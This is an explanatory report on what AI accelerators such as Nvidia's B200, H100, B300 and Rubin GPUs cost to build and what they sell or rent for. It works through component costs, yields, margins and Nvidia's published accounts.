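# Manufacturing Cost and Sale Price of AI Accelerators

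## What do "cost" and "price" mean for an AI accelerator?

An AI accelerator is a chip module for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), AI chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, and they sell for several times what they cost to make. The multiple depends on which costs an analyst counts and on whether the price is for a bare module, a full rack of servers or an hour of use, so two analysts can correctly report very different margins for the same chip.

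### The parts

Nvidia's B200, a GPU from the 2024 Blackwell generation, is a useful example. According to the research group Epoch AI, it does its computing on two logic dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading foundry (a maker of chips designed by other firms), prints such dies on round 12-inch wafers and cuts them out. The dies sit beside 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the dies working.

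Joining the dies and memory stacks is a separate manufacturing step. TSMC's advanced packaging process, CoWoS, places them side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin wiring layer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The finished package then goes onto a board with power-delivery parts to form the module.

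Some dies and packages fail testing, and the share that passes is called the yield. Yield affects cost because the dies and memory in a failed package are scrapped with it. If one package in five fails, the cost of each good package includes 1.25 sets of dies and memory.

### From the equipment maker to the user

The supply chain starts with the companies that make chip factory equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which print the finest circuit patterns, and firms such as Applied Materials supply the rest. TSMC buys these machines and makes the logic dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM, which TSMC packages with the dies. Nvidia owns none of these factories. Its *Annual Review* (2026), which contains its annual filing to US regulators, describes a "fabless" strategy of designing the chips and hiring others for every phase of manufacturing.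 Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle assembly and final testing.

Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before. Ordering starts much earlier. Nvidia reports lead times of more than twelve months for some products, and it sometimes pays premiums or deposits to secure supply.

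Nvidia sells accelerators to server builders and distributors, and directly to cloud companies and AI developers. A server builder combines the accelerators with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. A cloud company installs the machines in a data centre and rents them out, so the final user may see only an hourly price. Google and Amazon design accelerators with partners (Broadcom for Google, Marvell and Alchip for Amazon) and install them in their own data centres. These chips are often not sold on the open market, so they have no observable sale price.

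When one company sells to another in the supply chain, the seller's profit becomes part of the buyer's cost. Few of these sellers face much competition. A survey of the AI supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives 2025 market shares of 100% for ASML in its scanners, about 90% for TSMC in advanced packaging, about 57% for the largest HBM maker and 86% for one firm in accelerators. The three largest cloud companies together hold 63% of their market. Concentration makes a high margin easier to sustain, though it does not prove that a seller charges one.

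### Which costs count

Manufacturing cost here means what the chip's designer pays for the parts, packaging, assembly and testing of one more working unit. Epoch AI's estimate for the B200 uses nearly the same definition. It includes the logic dies, memory, packaging, losses from failed packages, the board and module-level assembly. It excludes research, software, networking and everything else in the data centre.

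Company accounts define cost differently. Nvidia calculates gross profit by subtracting "cost of revenue" from revenue, and this cost also includes warranties, tariffs, shipping and write-downs of stock it cannot sell. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, it took a $4.5 billion charge for the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, after the US government began to require export licences. The charge lowered Nvidia's gross margin by about two percentage points without making its chips more expensive to produce, so a change in reported margin does not always reflect a change in pricing.

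Resource cost is the cost of the labour, energy, materials and wear on machinery that go into making a chip. Manufacturing cost also includes suppliers' profit margins. For example, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges around $17,500 for a wafer of the class that the B200 needs, and part of that is TSMC's profit. Resource cost is harder to estimate because suppliers have their own suppliers. TSMC's expenses include what it paid ASML, which also earns a margin. An estimate of resource cost therefore depends on how far up the supply chain the analyst subtracts margins.

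Fixed cost is spending that does not depend on how many units a company sells. For example, designing a chip and writing the software that runs on it cost the same whether the company sells a thousand chips or a million. Manufacturing cost excludes this spending, but the sale price still has to cover it.

### From margin to price

Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after production costs and before research, sales and administration:

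gross margin = (price − cost) / price

Solving for the price gives

price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

At a gross margin of 75%, close to what Nvidia reports for the company as a whole, the price is the cost divided by 0.25, or four times the cost. A unit that costs $100 to produce sells for $400. Markup is the same $300 gap as a share of cost instead of price, so a 75% gross margin is a 300% markup. People often confuse the two, so it is worth checking which one a source means.

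| Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 150% |
| 75% | 4 | 300% |
| 80% | 5 | 400% |
| 90% | 10 | 900% |

The multiple of price over cost rises steeply at the high-margin end of the table. If cost stays the same, a drop in margin from 80% to 75% cuts the price by a fifth, while a drop from 50% to 45% cuts it by only about 9%. A small error in estimating a high margin therefore produces a large error in the multiple.

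Margins at successive layers multiply. Suppose that suppliers keep half of what the designer pays them, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. Then the unit with a manufacturing cost of $100 has a resource cost of $50, and the $400 price is eight times resource cost. In general,

price = resource cost / ((1 − supplier margin) × (1 − designer margin))

Applied to two dates, the formula also separates the level of a margin from its change:

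new price / old price = (new cost / old cost) × (1 − old margin) / (1 − new margin)

If the margin stays the same, whether at 10% or 90%, the last fraction equals one and price falls exactly as fast as cost. The two change at different rates only if the margin changes. For example, if the cost of a unit halves from $100 to $50 while the margin rises from 50% to 75%, the price stays at $200. Something like this can happen without any decision to raise prices, since Nvidia notes that its pricing "generally does not fluctuate with short-term changes in our costs".

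### A price for what?

Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, then clarified that pricing would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a chip-level margin of about 80%, which fits that range. The clarification still matters because Nvidia typically delivers its data-centre products as modules, subsystems or whole racks, along with software and services.

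A module is one accelerator. A server holds several modules, plus ordinary processors, network adapters and storage. One of Nvidia's Blackwell racks links 72 GPUs with 36 central processors in a liquid-cooled cabinet. Dividing the rack's price by 72 gives a price per GPU, but this is not the price of a module because it includes the rack's other hardware. For example, suppose a hypothetical rack sells for $50,000 per GPU, with modules that cost $8,000 each to make and other hardware that costs $12,000 per GPU. The gross margin on the rack is 60%, but comparing its price with the module cost alone gives 84%, because that calculation omits the cost of the processors, switches and cooling.

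Chip-level margins differ from company-wide ones for the same reason. Epoch AI points out that most Blackwell revenue comes from integrated subsystems, which likely have lower margins than the chip alone would suggest, so Nvidia's realised margin is probably below the chip-level figure. Nvidia says its gross margin fell in fiscal 2026 partly because it moved from selling boards to selling full data-centre systems. Its company-wide figure also includes gaming cards, networking equipment and paid software.

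Hourly rental prices are even less closely tied to manufacturing cost. Suppose a cloud company pays $40,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, and expects to rent it out for four years. That is about 35,000 hours, so the hardware costs $1.14 an hour if it is always rented, or $1.63 at 70% occupancy. The company must also cover electricity, the building, staff and interest before it makes a profit. Hourly rates can also fall because an older chip has become less attractive or because cloud companies have more accelerators than customers want to rent, even if the cost of a new module hasn't changed.

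Even two module prices may not be comparable. A newer module usually does more work than the one it replaces, so its price can rise while computing gets cheaper. Price-performance, the computing performance per dollar, corrects for this if the price and performance are for the same piece of equipment.

### What the margin pays for

Part of a 75% gross margin has to cover fixed costs, so profit is less than 75 cents on each dollar of sales. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, and in fiscal 2026 the company spent $18.5 billion on research and development and $4.6 billion on sales and administration. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after these expenses are also subtracted, and that year it was almost 11 percentage points lower than gross margin.

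Operating expenses grow, but not with each chip. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had 103% more revenue than a year earlier and 57% more operating expenses, so those expenses fell from about 10% of revenue to about 8%. When sales boom, the same research spending is spread over more units, and the operating margin moves closer to the gross margin. In a slump, it is spread over fewer units and the two margins move apart. A company that had cut its price to manufacturing cost would then have nothing left from sales to pay its engineers.

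For Nvidia at present, though, fixed costs explain only a small part of the gap between price and cost. According to its latest annual filing, Nvidia has invested just over $76.7 billion in research and development since its founding in 1993, which is less than its operating income of $77.5 billion in that October quarter alone.

Some of the remainder may be scarcity rent, the part of a price that exists because producers cannot expand output quickly. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Logic wafers were less of a constraint because the four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge capacity and could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs.

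Scarcity rent can go to a supplier instead of the company that sells the chip. If memory makers raise prices in a shortage, they collect the rent, and Nvidia's manufacturing cost rises even though the chip uses the same resources. If the memory makers have already signed contracts at a lower price, Nvidia can collect the rent from its own customers as a higher margin. Scarcity rent also differs from the profit a seller earns because customers depend on its software, since new factories would reduce the rent but might not reduce the software advantage.

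These distinctions help determine whether the trend in price misstates the trend in cost, and by how much. Researchers often use records of price-performance, which show what buyers paid, to judge how quickly computing has become cheaper. If accelerator sellers' margins widened over the same years, these records understate the fall in manufacturing cost. If their suppliers' margins widened too, the records understate the fall in resource cost by even more.

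The other question is whether lower margins during a takeoff would lead to more accelerators or only transfer money from sellers to buyers. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement or the growth of the economy, which would make compute unusually valuable. If the designer's gross margin fell from 75% to 50% at an unchanged manufacturing cost, the price would halve and the same budget could pay for twice as many accelerators. But factories that are already full could not double their output just because buyers had money left over.

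## What does it cost to build one accelerator?

Nvidia does not publish what any single chip costs to make, so all public figures are outside estimates. The most detailed is Epoch AI's estimate for the B200, which is based on analysts' reports, teardowns and TSMC's disclosures. It is about $6,400 per module, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300.

### The B200, part by part

Epoch AI estimates that a 12-inch wafer costs $17,000 on 4NP, the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for the B200. The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly

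dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. The second term removes the dies that the edge cuts off. A 12-inch wafer is 300 mm across, and in its component data Epoch AI leaves out a 3 mm rim, so d is 294 mm. For dies of 800 mm², the formula gives about 62.

Many of those 62 dies will not work. A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI estimates the B200's die yield at 40% to 70%, with 60% most likely. At 60%, a wafer has about 37 good dies that cost $457 each, or $914 for the two in a B200.

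At $15 per gigabyte, the 192 GB of memory costs $2,880. Epoch AI allows for $14 to $17 per gigabyte because memory makers negotiate HBM prices with each customer, and those prices depend on volume and contract length.

Packaging adds about $1,100, and Epoch AI counts roughly another $1,000 for dies and memory lost in packages that fail. That leaves about $500 of the total for the board, power-delivery parts, assembly and testing. This looks reasonable, since Epoch AI allows from about $250 to $800 for such parts in other accelerators, with an older Google TPU at the low end and AMD's MI355X at the high end.

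| Item | Calculation | Cost per good module |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | 2 × $17,000 / (62 × 0.60) | $914 |
| HBM | 192 GB × $15 | $2,880 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | ($914 + $2,880) × (1/0.80 − 1) | $948 |
| Advanced packaging | from TSMC's revenue | $1,100 |
| Board, power parts, assembly, testing | remainder | $500 |
| Total | | $6,342 |

The dies that do the computing make up only about 14% of the cost, so the wafer price has little effect on the total. Epoch AI's component data use a wafer price of $17,500 instead of $17,000, which adds about $34 to the cost of a finished module.

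### Why failed packages are expensive

Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of B200 packages pass testing. The table uses the midpoint, 80%, so making one good package takes an average of 1.25 sets of dies and memory. Those 1.25 sets cost $4,742, while the one set inside the package costs $3,794. The $948 in the table is the difference.

A failed package costs Nvidia $3,794 in parts that had already passed their own tests, while a die that fails before packaging costs only its share of the wafer, about $274. Raising packaging yield from 80% to 90% would save $527 per module, compared with $163 for raising die yield from 60% to 70%.

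About $720 of the $948 in lost value is HBM that never reaches a customer. Adding the memory in the working module brings the memory cost to $3,600, or 57% of the total cost of a B200, which is slightly more than the usual estimate of about half.

Epoch AI applies the yield adjustment only to the dies and the memory. It calculates the packaging price by dividing TSMC's revenue by the number of good packages, so that price already reflects failures. The board and power parts go on after the package passes its final test, so a failed package does not waste them.

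### Working out the packaging price

No public source gives the price of a Blackwell package, so Epoch AI estimates it from TSMC's revenue. It takes the share of that revenue that comes from advanced packaging and attributes 70% to 85% of it to CoWoS. It then estimates Nvidia's share of the CoWoS revenue and divides that by 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell units.

Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS revenue is the hardest to estimate. Nvidia reportedly uses 63% to 70% of CoWoS capacity, measured in wafers, but some wafers cost more than others. Blackwell packages are large and complicated, so Epoch AI multiplies the capacity share by 1.0 to 1.3 to get a revenue share. It rules out a factor below 1.0 because it considers Nvidia's packages unlikely to be cheaper than average. This is reasonable, but no published price supports it.

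The price of a packaging wafer allows a rough check on this estimate. Epoch AI's component data put it at $17,000 for CoWoS-L, the version of the process that TSMC uses for Blackwell. Two 800 mm² dies and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm cover almost 2,600 mm², and about 17 squares of that size fit on a wafer. Each good package therefore costs $1,250 if 80% of them work, or $1,110 if 90% do. The two methods agree to within a couple of hundred dollars, although Epoch AI supplied the inputs for both.

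### How uncertain is the total?

Epoch AI handles the uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its range, adds up the cost, and repeats this many times. For die yield and memory price, it draws from a triangular distribution, in which values near the most likely one are more common than values at the ends. The spread of the totals gives a range for the cost of a module, excluding research, software and networking.

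Changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their central values shows which matters most:

| Input | Total at the cheap end | Total at the expensive end |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging yield (95% or 65%) | $5,590 | $7,440 |
| Packaging price ($780 or $1,520) | $6,020 | $6,760 |
| Die yield (70% or 40%) | $6,180 | $6,910 |
| HBM price ($14 or $17 per GB) | $6,100 | $6,820 |

The packaging prices in the table come from setting Epoch AI's CoWoS share, capacity share, revenue factor and unit count to their extremes at the same time. Even so, packaging yield changes the total cost more than twice as much as any other input. Epoch AI describes its uncertainty about the cost of failed packages as wide. Its range of $420 to $1,700 corresponds to yields of about 90% down to 69%.

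A B200 would cost about $9,100 if every input in the table took its worst value and about $4,900 if every input took its best. Epoch AI's range is much narrower because its simulation draws each input independently, and independent inputs rarely all land at the same extreme. But the inputs may be correlated. A new product can have poor die yields and poor packaging yields in the same months, which would make costs vary more than they do in the simulation.

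The cost also depends on when the chip was made. Blackwell's packaging yields were low at first. According to Epoch AI's component data, a change to the chip's masks (the stencils for its circuit patterns) fixed the problem by late 2024, and yields improved further through 2025. At a yield of 90% and otherwise unchanged inputs, a B200 costs about $5,820 to build. Memory prices have since surged, which raises the cost. Each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $240 to a B200 at 80% packaging yield and $213 at 90%. For a unit built in late 2026, the memory price is probably more uncertain than the yield.

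### The H100 and H200

Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, is simpler to build. Its H100 has one large die and 80 GB of memory. In 2023 the financial firm Raymond James estimated that an H100 cost $3,320 to make, a figure that circulated widely after a Barron's writer posted it on social media. Tom's Hardware cautioned in *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* that the depth of the analysis behind the estimate was unclear.

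Tom's Hardware reported newer figures from a Raymond James analyst of around $3,100 for the H100 and $6,000 for the B200. The B200 figure is about 6% below Epoch AI's estimate and well inside its range. This agreement gives some support to Epoch AI's total, but Raymond James has not published a parts list, so the two estimates could still differ on the cost of individual components.

For the H200, which has 141 GB of newer memory, Epoch AI uses a cost of $3,480. The inputs for the B200 give roughly the same figure. One die at $457 and 141 GB of memory at $15 per GB come to $2,572, or about $2,650 after a 3% loss in packaging. That leaves about $830 for packaging, the board and other parts. The packaging loss is small because TSMC packages Hopper chips with CoWoS-S, an older version of its CoWoS process with yields of 95% to 99%.

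The 5% difference between Raymond James's $3,320 estimate for the H100 and Epoch AI's $3,480 estimate for the H200 is not a reliable measure of how much more the H200 costs to build. The H200's additional 61 GB of memory alone costs over $900 at Epoch AI's price. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's H200 estimate gives about $2,540 for an H100, well below either of Raymond James's figures. The gap may partly reflect changes in memory prices and yields between 2023 and 2025, and partly different methods. The public estimates are too rough to show how the cost of a Hopper module changed from one year to the next.

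Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost* is more careful. It describes a physical teardown of the H200, with a bill of materials, wafer and packaging costs, and estimated margins, but the report is paywalled and none of these numbers are public.

### A test against Nvidia's accounts

A company normally records unsold stock at its production cost, but its accounts usually combine many products, so the cost of any one can't be worked out from them. The H20 is an exception because the US export restrictions of April 2025 left Nvidia with a large stock of this one Hopper chip that it could no longer sell.

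Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its own estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range outside reports had given for the number of H20s that the restrictions had stranded. Dividing the write-down by the reported count gives a cost of $2,710 to $3,170 per chip.

Epoch AI's figure of $3,480 for an H200 gives a second way to estimate the cost of an H20. An H20 has 96 GB of memory, 45 GB less than an H200. Subtracting the cost of that 45 GB leaves about $2,780, which is within the implied range. At that cost, $1.9 billion would pay for about 680,000 H20s.

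The $1.9 billion in this division is more reliable than the chip count because it comes from Nvidia and does not depend on Epoch AI's assumptions. The chip count comes from outside reports, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. If someone produced that count by dividing a dollar amount by an assumed cost per chip, the check is partly circular.

The contents of the $1.9 billion are also uncertain. It may have included unfinished chips or loose memory, in which case a finished H20 cost less than the division gives. Or Nvidia may have left out the value of parts it expected to reuse, in which case a finished H20 cost more. Dividing the whole $4.5 billion H20 charge by the same count would give $6,400 to $7,500, as much as a B200. But the whole charge is the wrong figure to use, because the rest of it presumably covered parts that Nvidia had promised to buy and could not cancel.

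The check can therefore rule out a large error but not a small one. The accounts are consistent with an H20 cost of $2,800 or $3,100, but not $1,500 or $6,000. The check also provides little evidence about the most uncertain part of the B200 estimate, the cost of failed packages. Failed packages account for almost none of the H20's cost because it has a single compute die and uses the mature packaging process. Epoch AI could be right about the H20 and still be wrong by $1,000 about the B200.

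Nvidia's inventory of H200s is less informative about unit cost. Reuters reported that the company held about 700,000 of them at the end of 2025. At $3,480 each, they would account for $2.4 billion of the $8.8 billion of finished goods on Nvidia's balance sheet. This is possible, but even at three times that cost they would total less than $8.8 billion.

The size of the HBM market provides a better test, because it limits how high the price of memory can be. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips used $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025, including memory lost in failed packages. Micron, a memory maker, put the whole market at $35 billion. If the designers had paid more than about 11% above Epoch AI's prices for the same quantity, their purchases would have exceeded the entire market. The test depends on Epoch AI's chip counts and sets no lower limit on the price. Still,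 it makes it unlikely that Epoch AI seriously underestimated the cost of memory, the B200's largest component, at least at 2025 prices.

### The B300 and Rubin

The B200 is no longer typical of what Nvidia sells. By the last quarter of 2025, the B300 (Blackwell Ultra) made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales in Epoch AI's data. The Rubin generation followed in 2026. According to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs if each rack holds the standard 72.

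Epoch AI's inputs can be extended to estimate the cost of a B300, which has 288 GB of memory compared with the B200's 192 GB. Epoch AI assumes that packaging a B300 costs 25% to 40% more. If the dies and other parts are unchanged, a B300 costs about $8,500 to build at a packaging yield of 80% and $7,770 at 90%. That is roughly a third more than a B200, and the price of the additional memory, before any packaging losses, accounts for two-thirds of the increase.

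The published numbers for Rubin are less reliable. Several are for a Superchip, a board with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera central processor. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the board's cost at $38,902, of which $24,297, or 62%, is memory. Most of the memory cost is for the central processor's 1.5 terabytes, which cost $19,355. The HBM4 (the newest generation of HBM) on each GPU costs $4,943.

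The breakdown probably leaves out one GPU's memory, which would put the board's cost closer to $43,800. The memory total equals the processor's memory plus the HBM for one GPU, but the board has two. If the $4,943 covered both GPUs, HBM4 would cost less than $9 per gigabyte, far below what Epoch AI assumes for the older HBM3E. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin成本拆解曝光 記憶體佔62%、SOCAMM2成本更勝HBM4* (2026) also gives a 62% share for memory and nearly $20,000 for the processor's part, but the figures match so closely that they probably come from the same analysis.

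The configuration may also be out of date. *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory* (Zafar, 2026) summarises an analysis by the investment firm GF Securities, which expects Nvidia to halve the processor memory in its standard racks. This would cut the board's cost by almost $10,000 without changing the GPUs, so a Superchip's cost is a poor guide to the cost of an accelerator. Without the processor's memory, the original figure comes to less than $9,800 per GPU, or about $12,200 if the missing HBM is added back. Both amounts still include half the cost of the processor and the board.

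Estimates for a full rack are even further from manufacturing cost. Morgan Stanley's bill of materials for a Vera Rubin rack totals $7.8 million, but PC Gamer explains that this is what cloud companies pay. The $55,000 per Rubin GPU that Tom's Hardware quotes from the same research is also a selling price. GF Securities' bill of materials probably reflects selling prices too. It puts memory at $2.1 million, or 29% of the rack's cost, which implies a total of about $7.2 million, close to Morgan Stanley's.

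Rubin's module cost has to be estimated from its parts. The next table assumes two dies of Blackwell's size, cut from a 3 nm wafer that costs $20,000, Epoch AI's median price. It also assumes the B200's die yield and the B300's packaging and board costs. Packaging yield is 80% in every column. The first Rubin column uses Digital Citizen's memory cost, about $17 per gigabyte. The second uses $53 per gigabyte, which the investment firm Bernstein thinks HBM4 could reach in 2027, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

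| | B200 | B300 | Rubin, HBM4 at $17 | Rubin, HBM4 at $53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $910 | $910 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| Memory | $2,880 | $4,320 | $4,940 | $15,260 |
| Lost in failed packages | $950 | $1,310 | $1,500 | $4,080 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $1,460 | $1,460 | $1,460 |
| Board and other parts | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $6,340 | $8,500 | $9,480 | $22,380 |

A Rubin GPU costs about $9,500 or $22,400 to build, depending on the price of its memory. Even at a 90% packaging yield, the totals are still $8,600 and $20,100. GF Securities' numbers fall between the low and high cases. Subtracting the processors' $1.2 million share from its $2.1 million memory bill leaves about $12,500 of HBM4 per GPU, or $43 per gigabyte, though this may include Nvidia's markup.

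Nvidia's actual cost depends on contracts it has not published. Zafar notes that Nvidia signed long-term memory agreements before the shortage, so its cost in 2026 may be nearer the lower figure even if new buyers pay much more. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power* models the rack's cost line by line, but a licence costs $10,000. Until someone publishes comparable detail, $9,500 is a reasonable estimate of the cost of a Rubin GPU with memory bought at the old prices. With memory bought at the new prices, the GPU could cost twice as much.

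## What do buyers pay, and how much of it does Nvidia keep?

Nvidia does not publish a price list for its data-centre GPUs, and its contracts with large customers are private. The public figures come from analysts, resellers and press reports, and most are for a whole server or rack. They suggest that a B200 sells for five or six times what it costs to make, but they are not good enough to show how much less a giant cloud company pays than a small one.

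### Sale prices

*AI Server Cost Analysis* (Patel and Wong, 2023) put the price of Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, at around $270,000. Two years later, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) put the price of an H100 server at about $190,000. Both figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but the difference overstates how far the price of the GPU fell, because the DGX price includes Nvidia's markup on the entire server and other companies also build H100 servers.

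TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000* reported launch prices of $60,000 to $70,000 for a Blackwell Superchip and $3 million for a rack. Each Superchip has two GPUs and one processor, so the price per GPU, including half a processor, is $30,000 to $35,000, at the low end of the range Huang gave for a Blackwell GPU. The 36 Superchips in a rack account for $2.2 million to $2.5 million of its price. Patel and Nishball later put the same rack at $3.1 million for a typical hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies).

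Prices for newer hardware are less certain. IntuitionLabs, which compiles figures from other guides, gives $30,000 to $50,000 for a B200 and $3 million to $6.5 million for a rack of 72 B300s. Bernstein estimates $9.1 million for a Vera Rubin rack, according to *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. That includes $3.96 million for 72 GPUs at $55,000 each, about $3.2 million for memory and storage, and about $1.3 million for networking. The estimate is a forecast based on the memory prices Bernstein expects in 2027.

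| System | Date of figure | Price | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 server, 8 GPUs | May 2023 | $270,000 | $33,750 |
| H100 server, 8 GPUs | August 2025 | $190,000 | $23,750 |
| B200 server, 8 GPUs | September 2026 | $400,000–500,000 | $50,000–62,500 |
| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | August 2025 | $3.1 million | $43,100 |
| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | September 2026 | $3–6.5 million | $41,700–90,300 |
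| Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | Forecast for 2027 | $9.1 million | $126,400 |

The last column covers each GPU's share of the whole server or rack, but not the equipment that connects the machines to each other. Adding external networking and storage raises Patel and Nishball's figures from $190,000 to $250,000 for the server and from $3.1 million to $3.9 million for the rack.

Large buyers very probably get discounts, but the size of those discounts is unknown. In the table, a hyperscaler paid $43,100 per GPU for a rack, while ordinary quotes for a B200 server start at $50,000 per GPU. This gap is not a reliable measure of the discount, because the quotes are a year newer and prices rose in between. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that when memory became more expensive in early 2026, server makers raised the price of AI servers much more than their own component costs had risen.

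### Rental prices

Many users rent accelerators instead of buying them, and rents are easier to observe than sale prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the rates that 75 cloud providers post online. In November 2026, the median on-demand price per GPU-hour was $3.92 for an H100, $4.61 for an H200, $7.99 for a B200 and $9.32 for a B300. Customers who commit to a longer period pay less, with a median reserved price of $3.26 for an H100 and $5.02 for a B300. The on-demand and reserved prices come from different sets of providers, so the difference between them is not an exact discount.

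Customers often don't pay the posted price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed H100 rentals in mid-October, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised rate of $3.53. The two samples cover different providers and dates, but transaction prices are normally lower than advertised ones. According to SemiAnalysis, most rentals by value are privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. On-demand providers tend to hold their posted price steady while occupancy rises and falls, then change it all at once.

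Rentals of the same chip also differ in what they include. The H200 listings in Sarı's data range from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour and cover different server configurations and networks. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time at $5.97 per GPU-hour, more than twice the price in the completed-rental index.

The H100 rental composite in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. One-year contracts for the same chip hit a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March, as demand from AI agents filled nearly all available capacity.

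At the end of November 2026, reports on the market for Nvidia's chips conflicted. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rental price for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 an hour to about $11. But Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, cites two indices that rose over three months. Ornn's price for a B200 went from $6.38 to $8.92, and SemiAnalysis's went from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn recorded a small, one-off dip after the US restricted remote access to advanced chips for Chinese users. SpaceX's new price is still above both indices, so the cut may reflect a high old price more than a weakening market.

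### What the hourly price covers

If a B200 costs $35,000 and runs continuously for four years, its purchase price works out to $1.00 an hour. Its manufacturing cost of about $6,400 accounts for 18 cents of that. The other $7 of the posted rental price of $7.99 an hour covers the rest of the server, the network, running costs, idle hours and the cloud company's profit.

Bernstein's figures for Vera Rubin show how large these other costs are. One gigawatt of data-centre capacity holds about 3,557 racks, or 256,000 GPUs, and costs $47.3 billion to build and equip. Bernstein depreciates this at $7.9 billion a year and adds $1.3 billion a year for electricity at a fairly high price. If every GPU is always busy, the hourly cost per GPU is $3.52 for the equipment and buildings and $0.58 for power. The GPU itself, including its HBM, accounts for about $1.33 of the $3.52.

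Patel and Nishball assume that the older H100 costs a cloud company $1.42 an hour. A one-year contract at $1.70 an hour left the company with 28 cents, and one at $2.35 left it with 93 cents. The cost of a machine that was already running had barely changed, so the owner kept most of the increase. Nvidia benefits from higher rents only later, if cloud companies respond by ordering more GPUs or paying more for them.

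### Where $100 of Nvidia's revenue goes

NVIDIA's published accounts for the quarter to October 25, 2026 are much more reliable than any estimate for a single chip. The company had revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8%, operating expenses of $9.2 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion. The next table shows these figures as percentages of revenue for that quarter and the same quarter a year earlier.

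| Per $100 of revenue | Quarter to October 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $25.20 | $26.60 |
| Operating expenses | $7.90 | $10.20 |
| Operating profit | $66.90 | $63.20 |

If research takes the same share of operating expenses as in fiscal 2026, it accounts for a little over $6 of the $7.90. Nvidia also pays tax out of the $66.90. During the quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, almost as much as the $29.2 billion recorded cost of everything it sold.

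Operating profit per $100 of revenue rose by $3.70. Lower operating expenses contributed $2.30 of that, and a higher gross margin contributed the other $1.40.

Nvidia keeps a smaller share of its customers' total spending, because they also buy from other companies. Suppose Nvidia sells the GPUs with their HBM, the central processors and the networking in Bernstein's Vera Rubin data centre. These cost about $6.5 million per rack, or $23 billion per gigawatt. At its latest operating margin, Nvidia would keep $15.5 billion, about a third of the data centre's $47.3 billion cost. If Nvidia received the full price of every rack, it would keep 46%.

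### Why the chip margin is higher than the company's

At $35,000, the middle of Huang's range, a B200 has a gross margin of about 82%. The margin is 79% at $30,000, the low end of the range, and 84% at $40,000, the high end. All three are above the 75% that Nvidia reports for the company as a whole.

Gaming cards and other products outside the data centre can explain only a small part of the difference. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of the quarter's revenue, or 93%. If everything else had a gross margin of 50%, the data-centre margin would be 76.7%. Even if Nvidia made no gross profit on its other products, the figure would be 80.5%, still below 82%. Most of the gap must therefore come from what Nvidia sells to data centres alongside the GPUs.

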